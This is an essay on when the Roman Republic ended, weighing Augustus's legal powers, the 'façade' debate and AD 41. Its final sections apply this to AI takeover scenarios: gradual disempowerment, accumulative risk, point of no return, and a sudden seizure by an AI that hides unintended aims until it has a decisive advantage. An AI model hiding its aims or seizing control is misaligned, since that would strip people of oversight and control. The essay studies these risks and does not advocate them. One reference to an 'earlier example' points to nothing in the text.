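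Money helped keep the Guard united. Suetonius says that Claudius promised each man 15,000 sesterces, and Josephus's figure of 5,000 drachmas comes to about 20,000 sesterces. The lower sum was about five years' pay, and fifteen times what Augustus had left each guardsman in his will. The consuls had promised rewards too, but their own cohorts evidently thought an emperor was more likely to pay.

The attitude of ordinary citizens is harder to judge. Josephus first says that the people went home delighted to be rid of emperors. Later he says that they were glad about Claudius, because they thought emperors restrained greedy senators and might prevent another civil war. Suetonius mentions a crowd outside the Senate's meeting calling for one ruler and naming Claudius. Opinion may have changed overnight, or different crowds may have wanted different things. Either way, the Senate could not count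 on the people's support.

Claudius executed Chaerea and a few others, pardoned everyone else and ordered that everything said and done in those two days be forgotten. He did not enter the Senate until the thirtieth day. The following year Scribonianus, the governor of Dalmatia, rebelled at the urging of Vinicianus, one of the men senators had proposed as emperor. Scribonianus promised his two legions that he would restore the Republic, but they abandoned him within five days. Suetonius attributes their desertion to a bad omen, because the standards would not come out of the ground.

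### What AD 41 can show about 27 BC

The Senate was not necessarily powerless when Octavian handed back the provinces in 27 BC. He and his successors may have created much of the weakness that defeated the consuls in AD 41. In 27 BC Rome had no permanent camp of guards. Proconsuls still led legions in Macedonia and Africa, and Marcus Crassus celebrated his triumph that summer. Every senator over forty had grown up when several men could compete for power. By AD 41 almost no one had commanded an army except as an emperor's deputy, and soldiers had received gifts and pay from one family all their lives.

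The comparison is also imperfect in the other direction, because the Senate of AD 41 had a day without an emperor, while the Senate of 27 BC had Octavian in the room. The earlier Senate's greater experience did not by itself give it a better chance.

The events of AD 41 show that the old offices kept their formal authority. The consuls could summon the Senate, issue edicts and command the city cohorts without a new law. But they lacked soldiers who would keep obeying them once a rival had made a better offer. For the 20s BC, Augustus's illness in 23 is better evidence, because people already assumed that the next ruler would come from his circle.

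### The law on Vespasian's powers

In AD 69, after the emperor Nero's death, four men held or seized the throne, and Vespasian, the commander in Judaea, won. The Senate voted him the usual powers in December. Part of the resulting law survives on a bronze tablet in the Capitoline Museums in Rome. Its text includes the term "law" but keeps the wording of a Senate decree, so the assembly probably passed the Senate's draft unchanged. The beginning is lost and may have dealt with his imperium and tribunician power. The surviving text has eight clauses and a penalty section.

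| What Vespasian may do | Precedents named |
|---|---|
| Make treaties with whomever he wishes | Augustus, Tiberius, Claudius |
| Convene the Senate and put or withdraw motions | Augustus, Tiberius, Claudius |
| Have meetings held on his orders count as regular ones | None |
| Have his candidates receive special consideration in elections | None |
| Extend the city's sacred boundary | Claudius |
| Do whatever he judges to be in the public interest | Augustus, Tiberius, Claudius |
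| Ignore the laws from which his predecessors were exempt | Augustus, Tiberius, Claudius |
| Have his earlier acts count as valid | None |

The law leaves out Nero, Vespasian's three short-lived rivals, and Caligula, whose acts Claudius had annulled. It presents the Principate as a series of lawful grants of power that began with Augustus.

The clause on the public interest is the most difficult. If the drafters were right, Augustus had a legal power to do almost anything he thought useful, yet he never mentions it in the *Res Gestae* and no narrative of his reign records it. The drafters may have had documents that are now lost, or they may have turned his practice into a legal right. The treaty clause has better support, since Strabo calls Augustus master of war and peace for life.

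The last clause made everything Vespasian had done before the law as valid as if the people had ordered it. He needed this because he counted his reign from 1 July AD 69, when the legions in Egypt swore loyalty to him, almost six months before the Senate voted.

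## Whether it was a disguise, and when the Republic ended

The senators who drafted the law on Vespasian's powers treated Augustus as someone the Romans had granted certain rights. About a century and a half later another senator, Cassius Dio, thought such grants had disguised a monarchy. Modern historians have defended both views, though some think Augustus had little to disguise, because he never claimed to have restored the old system.

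### A monarchy behind a staged refusal

Dio builds his case around a scene in 29 BC, when Octavian asks his two closest friends whether he should keep his power. Agrippa recommends democracy and Maecenas monarchy, in speeches that fill most of Book 52. Octavian takes Maecenas's advice, and in January 27 he offers to resign so that the Romans will seem to give him sole rule of their own accord. Győri compares the scene with one in the Greek historian Herodotus, in which Persian nobles in 522 BC debate the best form of government just before Darius becomes king. Dio probably had that model in mind, and his version of the conversation is not a reliable record.

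Cassius Dio writes that the Romans detested the name of monarchy, so their rulers avoided the titles of king and dictator and collected the functions of the old offices instead. The rulers wanted people to believe that others had granted them every power they held. Dio knew how the emperors he served presented themselves, but he could only infer that Augustus had planned to present himself that way.

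Tacitus's account of how Augustus gained power does not depend on a secret plan, and it could be true even if all of Augustus's refusals of power were sincere. At the start of the *Annals*, Tacitus writes that after the deaths of Brutus and Cassius in 42 BC there was no longer any army of the state, only the armies of party leaders. Once the other leaders were gone, Octavian won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with grain and everyone with peace. He then gradually took over the work of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws. Nobody opposed him, since the boldest men had died in battle or in the proscriptions, and the surviving nobles did better the more readily they obeyed.

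Edward Gibbon, the English historian of Rome's decline, restated Dio's view in 1776 when he called the system "an absolute monarchy disguised by the forms of a commonwealth". Ronald Syme gave this view new force in *The Roman Revolution*, published in the summer of 1939. According to *Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto*, the Italian historian Arnaldo Momigliano remembered reading the book in blacked-out Oxford and immediately seeing the link between Octavian's march on Rome and Mussolini's.

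Syme cared more about the men around Augustus than about his legal powers. He traced who received consulships, priesthoods and land, and found that a party of newcomers, many from the towns of Italy, had replaced much of the old nobility. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on what Augustus said about himself.

*Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto* raises an objection by asking why a man would carry out a coup only to fit his power back into the republican legal order he had meant to destroy. It also suggests that the politics of the 1930s may have shaped Syme's picture. Fascist scholars were then celebrating Augustus as a forerunner of Mussolini, and Syme accepted the comparison but drew the opposite moral from it.

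The objection assumes that Octavian wanted to destroy the whole system. He could have wanted to end the competition for armies but keep the offices, because he needed senators to fill them and had seen what happened to Caesar. Syme's account of who gained also does not depend on the comparison with Mussolini.

### A legal partnership

Theodor Mommsen, in his work on Roman public law published in the 1870s and 1880s, treated the grants of power as having real legal force. He argued that the *princeps* was a kind of magistrate who shared the government with the Senate, an arrangement historians call the dyarchy, or rule by two. In support, he could point to the division of the provinces, the separate treasuries and the Senate's role in choosing magistrates after AD 14.

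When Nero became emperor in AD 54, he came close to stating the theory. In the passage of Tacitus that Győri translates, he told the Senate that it would keep its ancient functions, that Italy and the public provinces would bring their business to the consuls, and that he would look after the armies entrusted to him. Suetonius adds that Nero promised to follow the principles of Augustus. So the idea of a division of labour was Roman, and senators evidently liked to hear it.

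Normally, each partner in a partnership can hold the other to the terms. The Senate never could, because the division Nero described in his speech gave the emperor all the soldiers. Interference also went only one way. Augustus issued rules for juries in Cyrene, a province of the people, but the Senate sent no instructions to the emperor's legate in Syria on its own initiative.

The Italian legal historian Vincenzo Arangio-Ruiz instead compared the Principate to a protectorate, in which a weaker state keeps its own laws and officials while a stronger one controls its defence and foreign relations. *Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto* finds this elegant but artificial, because no ancient text attributes such a plan to Augustus. The comparison is a better description of the system in practice than Mommsen's, since it allows for the imbalance of force. But Augustus did not govern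 a separate state, and he held his powers by votes of the Senate and people he was supposed to be protecting.

David Stockton, whom Lane quotes, has offered a more modest defence of the legal view. He wrote of the settlement of 28–27 BC, "By the mere act of defining his powers, Augustus necessarily delimited them". This is a fair point about the provinces, because listing the ones Augustus governed also established which he did not, and a proconsul who drew Asia by lot had a right to his year there. But Stockton considered the arrangements of 23 BC far less republican, because Augustus then held great powers for life without the offices that went with them.

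Lane also applies Kim Scheppele's modern idea of "autocratic legalism", in which rulers use lawful methods to hide autocratic aims. The idea fits the care Augustus took to obtain his votes, but it explains less well whether he was hiding anything. The modern rulers Scheppele describes want voters and courts to believe that democracy continues, and it is not clear that Augustus needed anyone to believe that the Republic did.

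### Whether anyone announced a restored Republic

Textbooks often say that Augustus claimed to have "restored the Republic" (*res publica restituta*). In *Res publica restituta*, Judge (1974) asked whether the claim was a modern illusion, a suspicion that rests largely on one broken inscription.

The stone is the calendar from Praeneste, which the scholar Verrius Flaccus, tutor to Augustus's grandsons, compiled. Its entry for 13 January concerns the oak crown. Győri prints the reason for the award as

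[quod rem publicam] P. R. rest[i]tui[t],

Modern editors have completed an inscription about Augustus to read "because he restored the state to the Roman people". The stone has "P. R." (for "the Roman people") and most of the verb "restored", but "the state" is missing and was supplied by editors. Judge (2019), in *The Failure of Augustus*, traces this addition to Mommsen, who proposed it in 1863 and had changed his mind by 1883. The revised *Cambridge Ancient History* dropped the idea in 1996, but textbooks went on repeating it.

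The gold coin of 28 BC has since shown that the verb could have another object, because its legend uses the same verb and abbreviation with "laws and rights". An editor could now fill the gap with *quod leges et iura*, which has fifteen letters, as does *quod rem publicam*. *Quod provincias*, "because he restored the provinces", has fourteen, and would agree with Ovid, who says that the provinces went back to the people on that day. Counting letters cannot decide between them, especially as editors have also supplied much of the rest of the entry. The calendar is therefore not evidence that anyone in Augustus's government said he had restored the *res publica*.

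In the so-called *Laudatio Turiae*, a long funeral inscription for his wife, a husband dates the good years of their marriage from the time when the world was at peace and the *res publica* restored. According to the historian John Rich, whom Lane cites, it is the only ancient source that certainly speaks of Augustus's restoration in these words. The triumvirs had condemned the husband to death, and his wife had pleaded with Lepidus on his behalf, so he had good reason to be grateful for courts and safety, whoever commanded the legions. Lane also mentions a lost inscription of 29 BC in which the Senate and people honoured Octavian for having saved the *res publica*, a compliment Cicero could have accepted for suppressing a conspiracy.

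Hurlet and Mineo (2009), in the conference collection *Le principat d'Auguste*, still treat the "restored *res publica*" as both a slogan and a programme, which appeared at the beginning of the 20s BC. The coin, the calendar and the husband's inscription all fit the slogan if it meant that the state was in working order again, but none of them fits if it meant that one-man rule was over.

Augustus came nearest to describing his aims in an edict that Suetonius quotes. He hoped to set the *res publica* "safe and sound" in its place, to be known as the author of the best possible order, and to die hoping that the foundations he had laid would last. He neither promises to step down nor says that he is founding something new. Suetonius calls the result a "new order" in the next sentence, but Judge remarks that Augustus would not have liked the term.

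### Whether Romans thought in constitutions

Judge also thinks the "façade" theory came from Greek political science, which explained everything else by changes of constitution. He argues that the Romans had no formal constitution and did not compete for power by proposing a new one, and that everyone who wanted control claimed to be defending the existing order. On this view, Augustus won the old contest between noble families more completely than anyone before him, and "the Empire" is a category that people later imposed to make the history neater.

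Judge's best evidence is the forum that Augustus opened in 2 BC. Statues of Rome's great men stood along its sides, with inscriptions describing what each had done in a crisis. Augustus said in an edict that he had put them there so that citizens could measure him, and later leaders, against their example. In February of that year the Senate, the knights and the people had named him father of his country, and the title appeared under his own chariot in the middle of the forum. The display presented him as the latest of many Roman leaders. Judge thinks it was an effort to stifle the growing belief that Augustus's power had changed the nature of leadership.

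The forum is also narrower than Augustus planned because the owners of some neighbouring property would not sell, and Suetonius says he did not dare to dispossess them. After Actium he had evicted people from Italian towns, but now he built around a few private houses. Ordinary property law was one part of the old order that had really returned, at least for people who owned property in Rome.

Judge is right about Dio's debate and that Augustus's own account of his motives deserves consideration. But his claim that Romans could not think of forms of government as a choice is too strong. Cicero had written about kingship, the rule of a few and the rule of the people as alternatives, and senators had killed Caesar because they thought he was choosing kingship. Augustus's efforts to avoid any title that suggested kingship make little sense unless his audience knew the difference.

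Judge's account of the end of the reign is also hard to accept. He thinks that Augustus deliberately reopened the competition in AD 14, as there was no formal arrangement for a successor. But Tiberius already held the powers he needed, so others could have competed with him only by starting a civil war.

### Consent

Fergus Millar reached a similar conclusion about the slogan with a different argument. In a 1973 article on the triumvirate and the Principate, he argued that the Senate and assemblies had gone on meeting under the triumvirs, so there was less to restore in 27 BC than the usual account assumes. He also pointed out that people of the time readily treated Augustus as a monarch. Lane notes that the earliest surviving use of *princeps* for him is in an ode of Horace, who asks him to enjoy being called "father" and "princeps" and a few words later calls him "leader". Horace published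 the poem while the settlement was still new, when Augustus's position as leader was already no secret.

If people knew that one man ruled, they may have wanted him to. The crowd that besieged the Senate in 22 BC asked Augustus to take more power than he was willing to accept, which fear cannot explain. For several years voters kept trying to make him consul. According to Tacitus, his defenders argued at his funeral that the only remedy for a country torn by civil strife was rule by one man, and that he had organised the state under the name of *princeps*, not as a kingdom or a dictatorship. His critics answered that the peace had been bloody. Tacitus wrote these speeches a century later, but both sides assume that one man had ruled.

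Judge explains the popularity more bluntly, arguing that Augustus was in power because he paid for it, through cash grants to the whole Roman plebs instead of a noble family's traditional clients. "No Roman would have turned a hair", he adds. Consent can be real even when it is paid for, since voters everywhere reward politicians who improve their lives. But nobody else could make a comparable offer, and by 22 BC the crowd could choose only which powers Augustus would hold.

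Senators' consent is even harder to judge. They could not safely vote no in the Senate, as their silence in January 27 BC suggests. Their complaints about taxes and marriage laws are better evidence of what they would resist, and no one records that they used those occasions to attack Augustus's position.

### The sentence on influence

Augustus gave his own explanation at the end of chapter 34 of the *Res Gestae*, claiming more *auctoritas* than anyone else but no more *potestas* than his colleagues in office. *Potestas* is the legal power of an office. *Auctoritas* is the standing that makes people follow a man when they do not have to, and under the Republic the Senate above all was supposed to have it.

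In 1925 the German Latinist Richard Heinze called this sentence the authentic explanation of the Principate. On his reading, Augustus had no extra power to compel, and led because others freely granted him more influence than anyone else had. Anton von Premerstein thought the Senate had even conferred *auctoritas* on him by decree, but there is no evidence for this. Many later books treat *auctoritas* as the key to the whole age. *Restoration of the Republic in 27 BC*, a teaching page from Ancient Roman History 31-14, uses it to explain everything Augustus lists in the previous thirty-three chapters.

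Rowe (2013), in *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus*, objects that no other ancient source repeats the idea or gives weight to the word. He searched databases of Latin texts and inscriptions and found mostly ordinary uses. Velleius writes of the *auctoritas* of the courts. Valerius Maximus, writing under Tiberius, describes someone other than Augustus as surpassing others in *auctoritas* and good sense. In the decree on Gnaeus Piso, the Senate hoped that soldiers would give most *auctoritas* to commanders who had shown the most loyal devotion to the name of the Caesars. The senators would have been careless to use the word this way if Romans had thought of *auctoritas* as the special foundation of Augustus's rule.

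Rowe suggests that the sentence refers to a particular event. In 28 BC Octavian became *princeps senatus*, the man listed first among the senators. Republican senators had treated the first speaker in a debate as the initiator of its result, and Cicero could use *princeps* and *auctor* together for the same person. The Greek version of the *Res Gestae* gives the idea some support by using a word for rank or dignity where the Latin has *auctoritas*.

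Andrew Lintott, an authority on the Roman constitution, objected that senators as such had no *potestas*, so a comparison with fellow magistrates would be a strange way to describe a rank in the Senate. Rowe answers that for Dio the title also placed a man in relation to past and present magistrates. The timing is another difficulty. Augustus writes "after this time" just after mentioning honours of January 27 BC, and most scholars have taken the phrase to refer to that date. Rowe takes it to mean "from my sixth and seventh consulships on", which is possible but less natural.

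His negative argument is stronger than his positive one. A single sentence that Augustus left at the end of his life is not enough to support a theory of how he governed, particularly when it leaves out his army. Most importantly, as the French epigraphist John Scheid says in a passage Rowe quotes, *auctoritas* was never separate from a man's offices, clients and fortune. Cicero had seen this by 56 BC. In a letter quoted in *Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto*, he complained that the men who were stronger in wealth, arms and power had become stronger in *auctoritas* as well, thanks to their opponents' stupidity. In 44 he wrote that the young Octavian had enough spirit but too little *auctoritas*, which Octavian gained only after he had acquired legions.

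### Who was deceived?

The republican forms were a disguise only if they deceived someone. They did not deceive Strabo, who under Tiberius called Augustus master of war and peace for life, and Greek-speaking provincials had no reason to be deceived either. The Latin *Res Gestae* says that Augustus handed over the state, but the Greek version at Ankara says, in the translation that Judaism and Rome prints, that he transferred "rights of ownership", which implies that Rome had been his property until then. Provincials also swore loyalty to his descendants, and soldiers received their pay in coins with his head on them.

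In 27 BC, when Augustus was thirty-five, people in Rome could see his tomb under construction. According to the teaching page, it was the largest monument to an individual that the city had ever had.

Velleius looks the most likely to have believed in the façade. He lists what the laws, courts and Senate recovered after the civil wars, adds that the magistrates got back their old powers, except that there were two more praetors, and sums this up as the recall of the old and ancient form of the *res publica*. But within a few lines he says that leading men put up buildings at the urging of the *princeps* and that the people kept offering Augustus the dictatorship. Elsewhere he mentions that people expected Marcellus to inherit his power. Velleius knew there was a ruler but apparently saw no contradiction, because by "form" he meant the courts, the offices and the dignity of the Senate.

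Strabo and Velleius therefore do not disagree, since Strabo was describing who decided on war and peace, and Velleius how public business was done. Amy Russell, whom Lane quotes, argues that the change was in political culture. She says the magistracies survived, but the magistrates all deferred to Augustus's informal influence.

Suetonius reports that on his deathbed Augustus recited the closing lines of a play, asking for applause if he had acted his part well. Brown, in *Res Publica Restituta?*, takes the words to sum up a career built on an illusion. But they are weak evidence for that view, because Greek comedies commonly ended with such a request, and comparing life to a play is not an admission of fraud.

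Augustus did hide some things. Maecenas and Agrippa rewrote his letters to the Senate under his seal. He stopped the publication of the Senate's proceedings and left the grant that gave him most of the legions out of the *Res Gestae*. The easiest thing to hide was how long the arrangement would last, and if he deceived anyone about something important, it was probably this. In 27 BC he promised to pacify his provinces within ten years, and a senator could reasonably have hoped that he would keep his word, or that he would die, as he nearly did in 23. Each renewal looked like a small extension of a familiar arrangement. John Rich, in a study that Lane discusses, describes this as an emergency becoming permanent.

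Augustus disguised several of his acts, but not his position. Most of what Dio took for concealment was closer to tact. Suetonius says that Augustus made every effort to keep anyone from resenting the new order, and men who might have killed a king could serve a *princeps* without feeling that they had surrendered. People may care very much that others observe a polite form even when it doesn't fool them. This also explains why the republican forms lasted for centuries after anyone could have mistaken them for self-government.

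### The dates compared

The table sets the proposed endings side by side, together with the two later occasions on which the Senate might have reversed the result.

| Date | Control of force | Legal basis | Chance of reversal | What contemporaries said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 BC | Caesar and Pompey each had an army | None for Caesar's invasion of Italy; a dictatorship later that year | High: Pompey was fighting, and senators killed Caesar in 44 | Cicero wrote that both men wanted to reign |
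| 43 BC | Three men in the West, Brutus and Cassius in the East | The lex Titia | Real until Philippi in 42 | The triumvirs announced that the people had chosen them to put the state in order |
| 31–30 BC | One man | The consulship, plus an oath of loyalty | Small: no rival army, though Octavian might die or resign | In 29 the Senate and people honoured him for saving the *res publica* |
| 27 BC | One man, though some proconsuls led legions | The consulship and a ten-year command | The Senate could lawfully let the command lapse | A coin of 28 announced that he had restored laws and rights |
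| 23 BC | As in 27 | A tribune's and a proconsul's powers | Uncertain if he had died of his illness | In 22 a crowd demanded that he become dictator |
| 19 BC | As in 27 | A consul's authority, or at least its signs | Small while he lived | Voters had kept a consulship open for him |
| AD 14 | Tiberius, once the mutinies ended | Powers he already held | Small: the mutineers who wanted a new ruler wanted Germanicus | Some people talked of freedom, more feared war |
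| AD 41 | The Praetorian Guard | The consuls' ordinary authority, then a vote of powers to Claudius | Open for about two days | The consuls' watchword was "Liberty"; a crowd called for one ruler |

Dio himself dates the end of the Republic differently in four successive books. At the start of Book 50, he writes that the Romans had lost their democratic government, and this is before Actium. In Book 51, Octavian holds all the power from the day of the battle. In Book 52, rule by one man begins again in 29 BC, and in Book 53 there is "strictly speaking" a monarchy from 27. These dates answer different questions more than they reflect mistakes, although Dio does not say so.

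Modern scholars have the same difficulty, dating a coup to 43, 36, 32 or 27 BC. *Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto* notes that Syme alone counted two marches on Rome, in 44 and 43, and another coup in 32. This is at least as good a reason to think that there were several coups as it is to stop talking about coups, as the chapter proposes. Octavian used or threatened force against the lawful authorities in 43 and again in 32, and each time he gained more control.

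Of the three things that "the end" can mean, the change in control of military force is the easiest to date. Tacitus chose 42 BC, when the last army that fought for the Senate's cause was beaten at Philippi. That is the best date for the Senate's loss of the power to resist, while 31–30 BC is the best date for the rise of a single ruler. Both dates rest on who commanded the soldiers, so establishing them doesn't require reading inscriptions or guessing at motives.

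Octavian's victory in August 30 BC gave him control of Rome, but his opponents could still have prevented a lasting monarchy. Sulla had also been master of Rome, and he had resigned. Julius Caesar had no rival army left after his last victory in 45 BC, yet a year later he was dead and the Senate was giving commands to generals again. Nobody in 30 BC could know that Octavian would live for another forty-three years, and if he had died in 23, historians might now describe his rule as one more episode in the civil wars. Preventing monarchy became harder as the proconsuls lost their legions one province at a time and the men who remembered a contested command grew old. It had certainly become impossible by AD 41, and probably before AD 14, but no single year stands out as the turning point.

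The legal changes are easy to date, but several of them could mark the end of the Republic. The lex Titia of 43 BC suspended the ordinary constitution, and the votes of 27, 23 and 19 BC built up a new position for Augustus beside it. In AD 14 the assemblies lost their say in who became a magistrate. That change has a good claim to be the legal end of the Republic if a republic is a state whose people elect their officials. The surviving law on the emperor's powers dates from AD 69, 111 years after the lex Titia. None of these measures abolished the consulship, the tribunate or the Senate, and no law formally ended the Republic.

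Contemporary recognition is an even worse guide to when the Republic ended, because it began before the event. In 59 BC, in another letter that *Documenti vecchi e nuovi su Ottaviano Augusto* quotes, Cicero complained that the Senate's power had passed not to the people but to three men without restraint, by whom he meant Caesar, Pompey and Crassus. The first clear account of a monarchy that Morstein-Marx and Rosenstein accept is Seneca's, from the mid-50s AD. Between those dates, Romans kept noticing a change but disagreed about when it had happened. The consul Saturninus, speaking in AD 41, blamed Julius Caesar and not Augustus. Josephus counted a hundred years since the consuls had last given the watchword, which places the change within a year or so of Cicero's complaint.

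## Why a takeover by AI systems might have no clear date

The Romans could see that power had moved to one man, but they disagreed for generations about when it had happened. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think an AI takeover could be similarly hard to date. By "AI takeover" they mean that AI systems gain effective control over human affairs against or without human consent. They think this could happen without any event that people could point to, while elections, courts and companies carried on. Others expect a sudden seizure of power or an obvious struggle.

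### The point of no return

People who want to reduce the danger of an AI takeover often try to predict when it will happen. One argument is that they should care more about the point of no return, the earlier date after which they can no longer prevent it. AI systems might not command armies or give orders to governments until years later.

Supporters of this argument give three examples. In the first, a laboratory has built a system more capable than any human and still keeps it confined, because nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the aims its makers intend. Rival laboratories will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The rivals' systems might take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to stop them.

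In the second example, many weaker systems spread through the economy. They improve faster than safety methods do, and they make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow AI development or keep the systems out of positions of power. Campaigners would have had a better chance earlier, when fewer people had a stake in the technology.

In the third example, AI is good at little except persuasion. It makes public argument so tribal that no government or laboratory will listen to warnings. Alternatively, the people who would have given the warnings quarrel with each other or lose their ability to judge what is true.

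The first example might have a rough date, such as the month when a rival's system is nearly ready. The other two have no date, because influence declines over several years, and the process could be well under way before anyone looks for it.

The idea is a good reason to act early, but a historian would find it hard to use because it depends on what people could still have done, which nobody can observe. The date also depends on whose chances we consider. A group of researchers could lose all its influence while two governments still had the power to sign a treaty.

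### How people could lose influence without a seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that AI could take control without a decisive moment. They first claim that economies, cultures and states mostly produce results people can live with, although nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line in two ways.

People influence the economy and the state through deliberate choices, as when they vote, strike or decide what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need them to do the work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A company pays its workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A government, even a dictatorship,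 needs taxpayers, clerks, soldiers and police, and it can't mistreat them too badly because they might refuse to cooperate.

AI could remove this second protection. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others. If AI systems could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, few other tasks would be left. Workers would lose their wages and with them most of their power as customers. Governments would get their revenue from taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. The deliberate choices would also lose force, since a strike by workers whom nobody needs has little effect.

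They add that society already rewards some things that harm people, such as addictive media, and that AI systems would pursue these rewards more efficiently. Trouble in one part of society would also spread to others. For example, companies that profited from replacing people could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Some remedies would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the worst case, people could not compete with AI systems for land and energy, and would struggle to get even basic necessities.

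Nobody has to plan this. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure because they fear falling behind each other. Each step is a decision to use a better tool, made by someone with the right to make it. No step transfers formal authority, so the law would contain no equivalent of the votes of 27 and 23 BC. Politicians might still pass every bill, but ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means.

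Prosperity could make the change harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a period in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a similar future for the United States in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She imagines that Americans would still vote, but parties would choose their candidates with biased AI tools supplied by big technology companies, and voters without jobs would elect whoever offered the best state payments. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

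These are arguments about incentives, and no society has yet tested them. The most doubtful step is from "institutions do not need people" to "people cannot control institutions". Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Voters could keep control if the officials and soldiers, or the AI systems that replaced them, continued to obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that any country that gives up efficiency to protect its citizens' influence will fall behind its competitors. Their case depends heavily on how severe the competition turns out to be and whether countries can agree to limit it.

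### Small harms and a final collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI, meaning risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a superhuman system seizing control, while an accumulative risk builds up from less severe harms. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, the harms Kasirzadeh has in mind include manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer networks, new biological threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None would be fatal alone, but together they would weaken society until another shock caused a collapse from which it could not recover.

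Unlike gradual disempowerment, her account ends in a collapse. People would know when it happened, but they might never agree on when it became likely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly combined gradual change with sudden collapse in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues quote his warning of a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which systems that try to expand their own influence come to dominate and then cause sudden breakdowns.

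| Account | How people lose control | What could be dated |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | AI systems seize power abruptly | The seizure, though perhaps not the time when it became possible |
| Accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down | The collapse, but not the weakening |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people and drift away from their interests | Possibly nothing |
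| Point of no return | Those who object lose their last chance to prevent the outcome | At best a rough period, identified afterwards |

Some people who argue that an AI takeover would be gradual still estimate dates. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to a handover between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. A ten-year range suits a handover with no single turning point, but such precise probabilities suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

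### Writers who expect a visible break

Much of the earlier work on AI takeover describes a sudden seizure of power, a view Jedlička associates with writers including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith. In a typical version, an AI system has aims its makers did not intend and hides them while it is weak. It acts once it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

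Deception can make even an abrupt takeover like this one hard to date. If the system could have won six months earlier but waited, it had effective control before anyone knew, and the obvious date would be too late. Similarly, the library donor in the earlier example may have controlled the board for years before it tried to defy him.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts Yudkowsky's view with researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of continuous but very fast progress. The two views differ mainly on whether one system could get far ahead of the rest. If progress is continuous, no system gets the chance to seize power alone. People hand over more and more of the economy to millions of AI systems, and the systems need not "go rogue" at any particular moment. Alexander thinks the decisive part of this process might take only three or four years. A historian might call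 that a single event, but people living through it would see many separate decisions.

Alexander also doubts that seeing the danger would be enough. Many Native American leaders understood that Europeans threatened their independence. But a leader who was losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and his rivals then had to make a deal with the French. Alexander expects the United States and China to be tempted in the same way to give AI systems important jobs before knowing whether they can trust them.

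Jedlička makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios leave out people's ability to fight back. He criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that makes each risk worse but not feedback that would slow it down. He thinks they treat society as a passive recipient of technology. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Writers in the American film and television industry struck in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička expects some people whose income depends on AI to defend it and others who have lost work or independence to organise against it. He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere, because the United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions.

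He adds that people may react to advanced AI before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that happens because people expect a technological breakthrough. If enough people believed a takeover was coming, their response could delay it, prevent it or start a different conflict.

The examples support Jedlička's claim that people would resist, but give less support to the idea that resistance would work. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer him, because they expect AI surveillance and automated police to make protest much harder. The timing of protest would therefore matter a great deal. A general strike would be a serious threat while employers still needed workers, but almost no threat afterwards. Jedlička accepts that AI systems might still attempt a takeover, and that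 events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

His objection is stronger as an argument about dates than about outcomes. Even a failed revolt shows who has effective control, and it happens on a particular day. The senators who obstructed Octavian in 32 BC lost, but their defeat is one reason historians can say so much about that year. A takeover with no date would require people to give up control without ever seriously trying to use it.

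The history of English kings is a useful test of whether a ruler can lose power that quietly. Some critics of gradual disempowerment point out that the kings' decline involved a great deal of violence. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave up their remaining powers more peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to these two. If AI takeover followed the same pattern, AI systems would take over some countries by force, and others would then give way without a fight.

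### Testing the comparison with Octavian

None of these writers on AI uses Augustus as an example. Kulveit and colleagues draw on oil states, Alexander on the European conquest of the Americas, and Jedlička on the Luddites. Lane compares Augustus with modern rulers who use legal methods to dismantle democracy, not with AI. None of them has defended or rejected the comparison between Augustus and an AI takeover.

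**A takeover may have no decisive moment.** The Augustan case is weak support for this claim, because Octavian first seized power by winning a war, and his victory at Actium has a clear date. The legal changes that followed are harder to date, because he collected powers and the old offices lost their independence over decades, with no obvious end to the process. Historians still disagree about when the Republic ended.

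A defender of the gradual view could point to the decades before 49 BC, when the Senate lost its hold over some generals' armies without any law that took it away. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, with the civil wars as the collapse. But those decades also saw open violence, and after Sulla's death lists people could see at the time that generals were dangerous.

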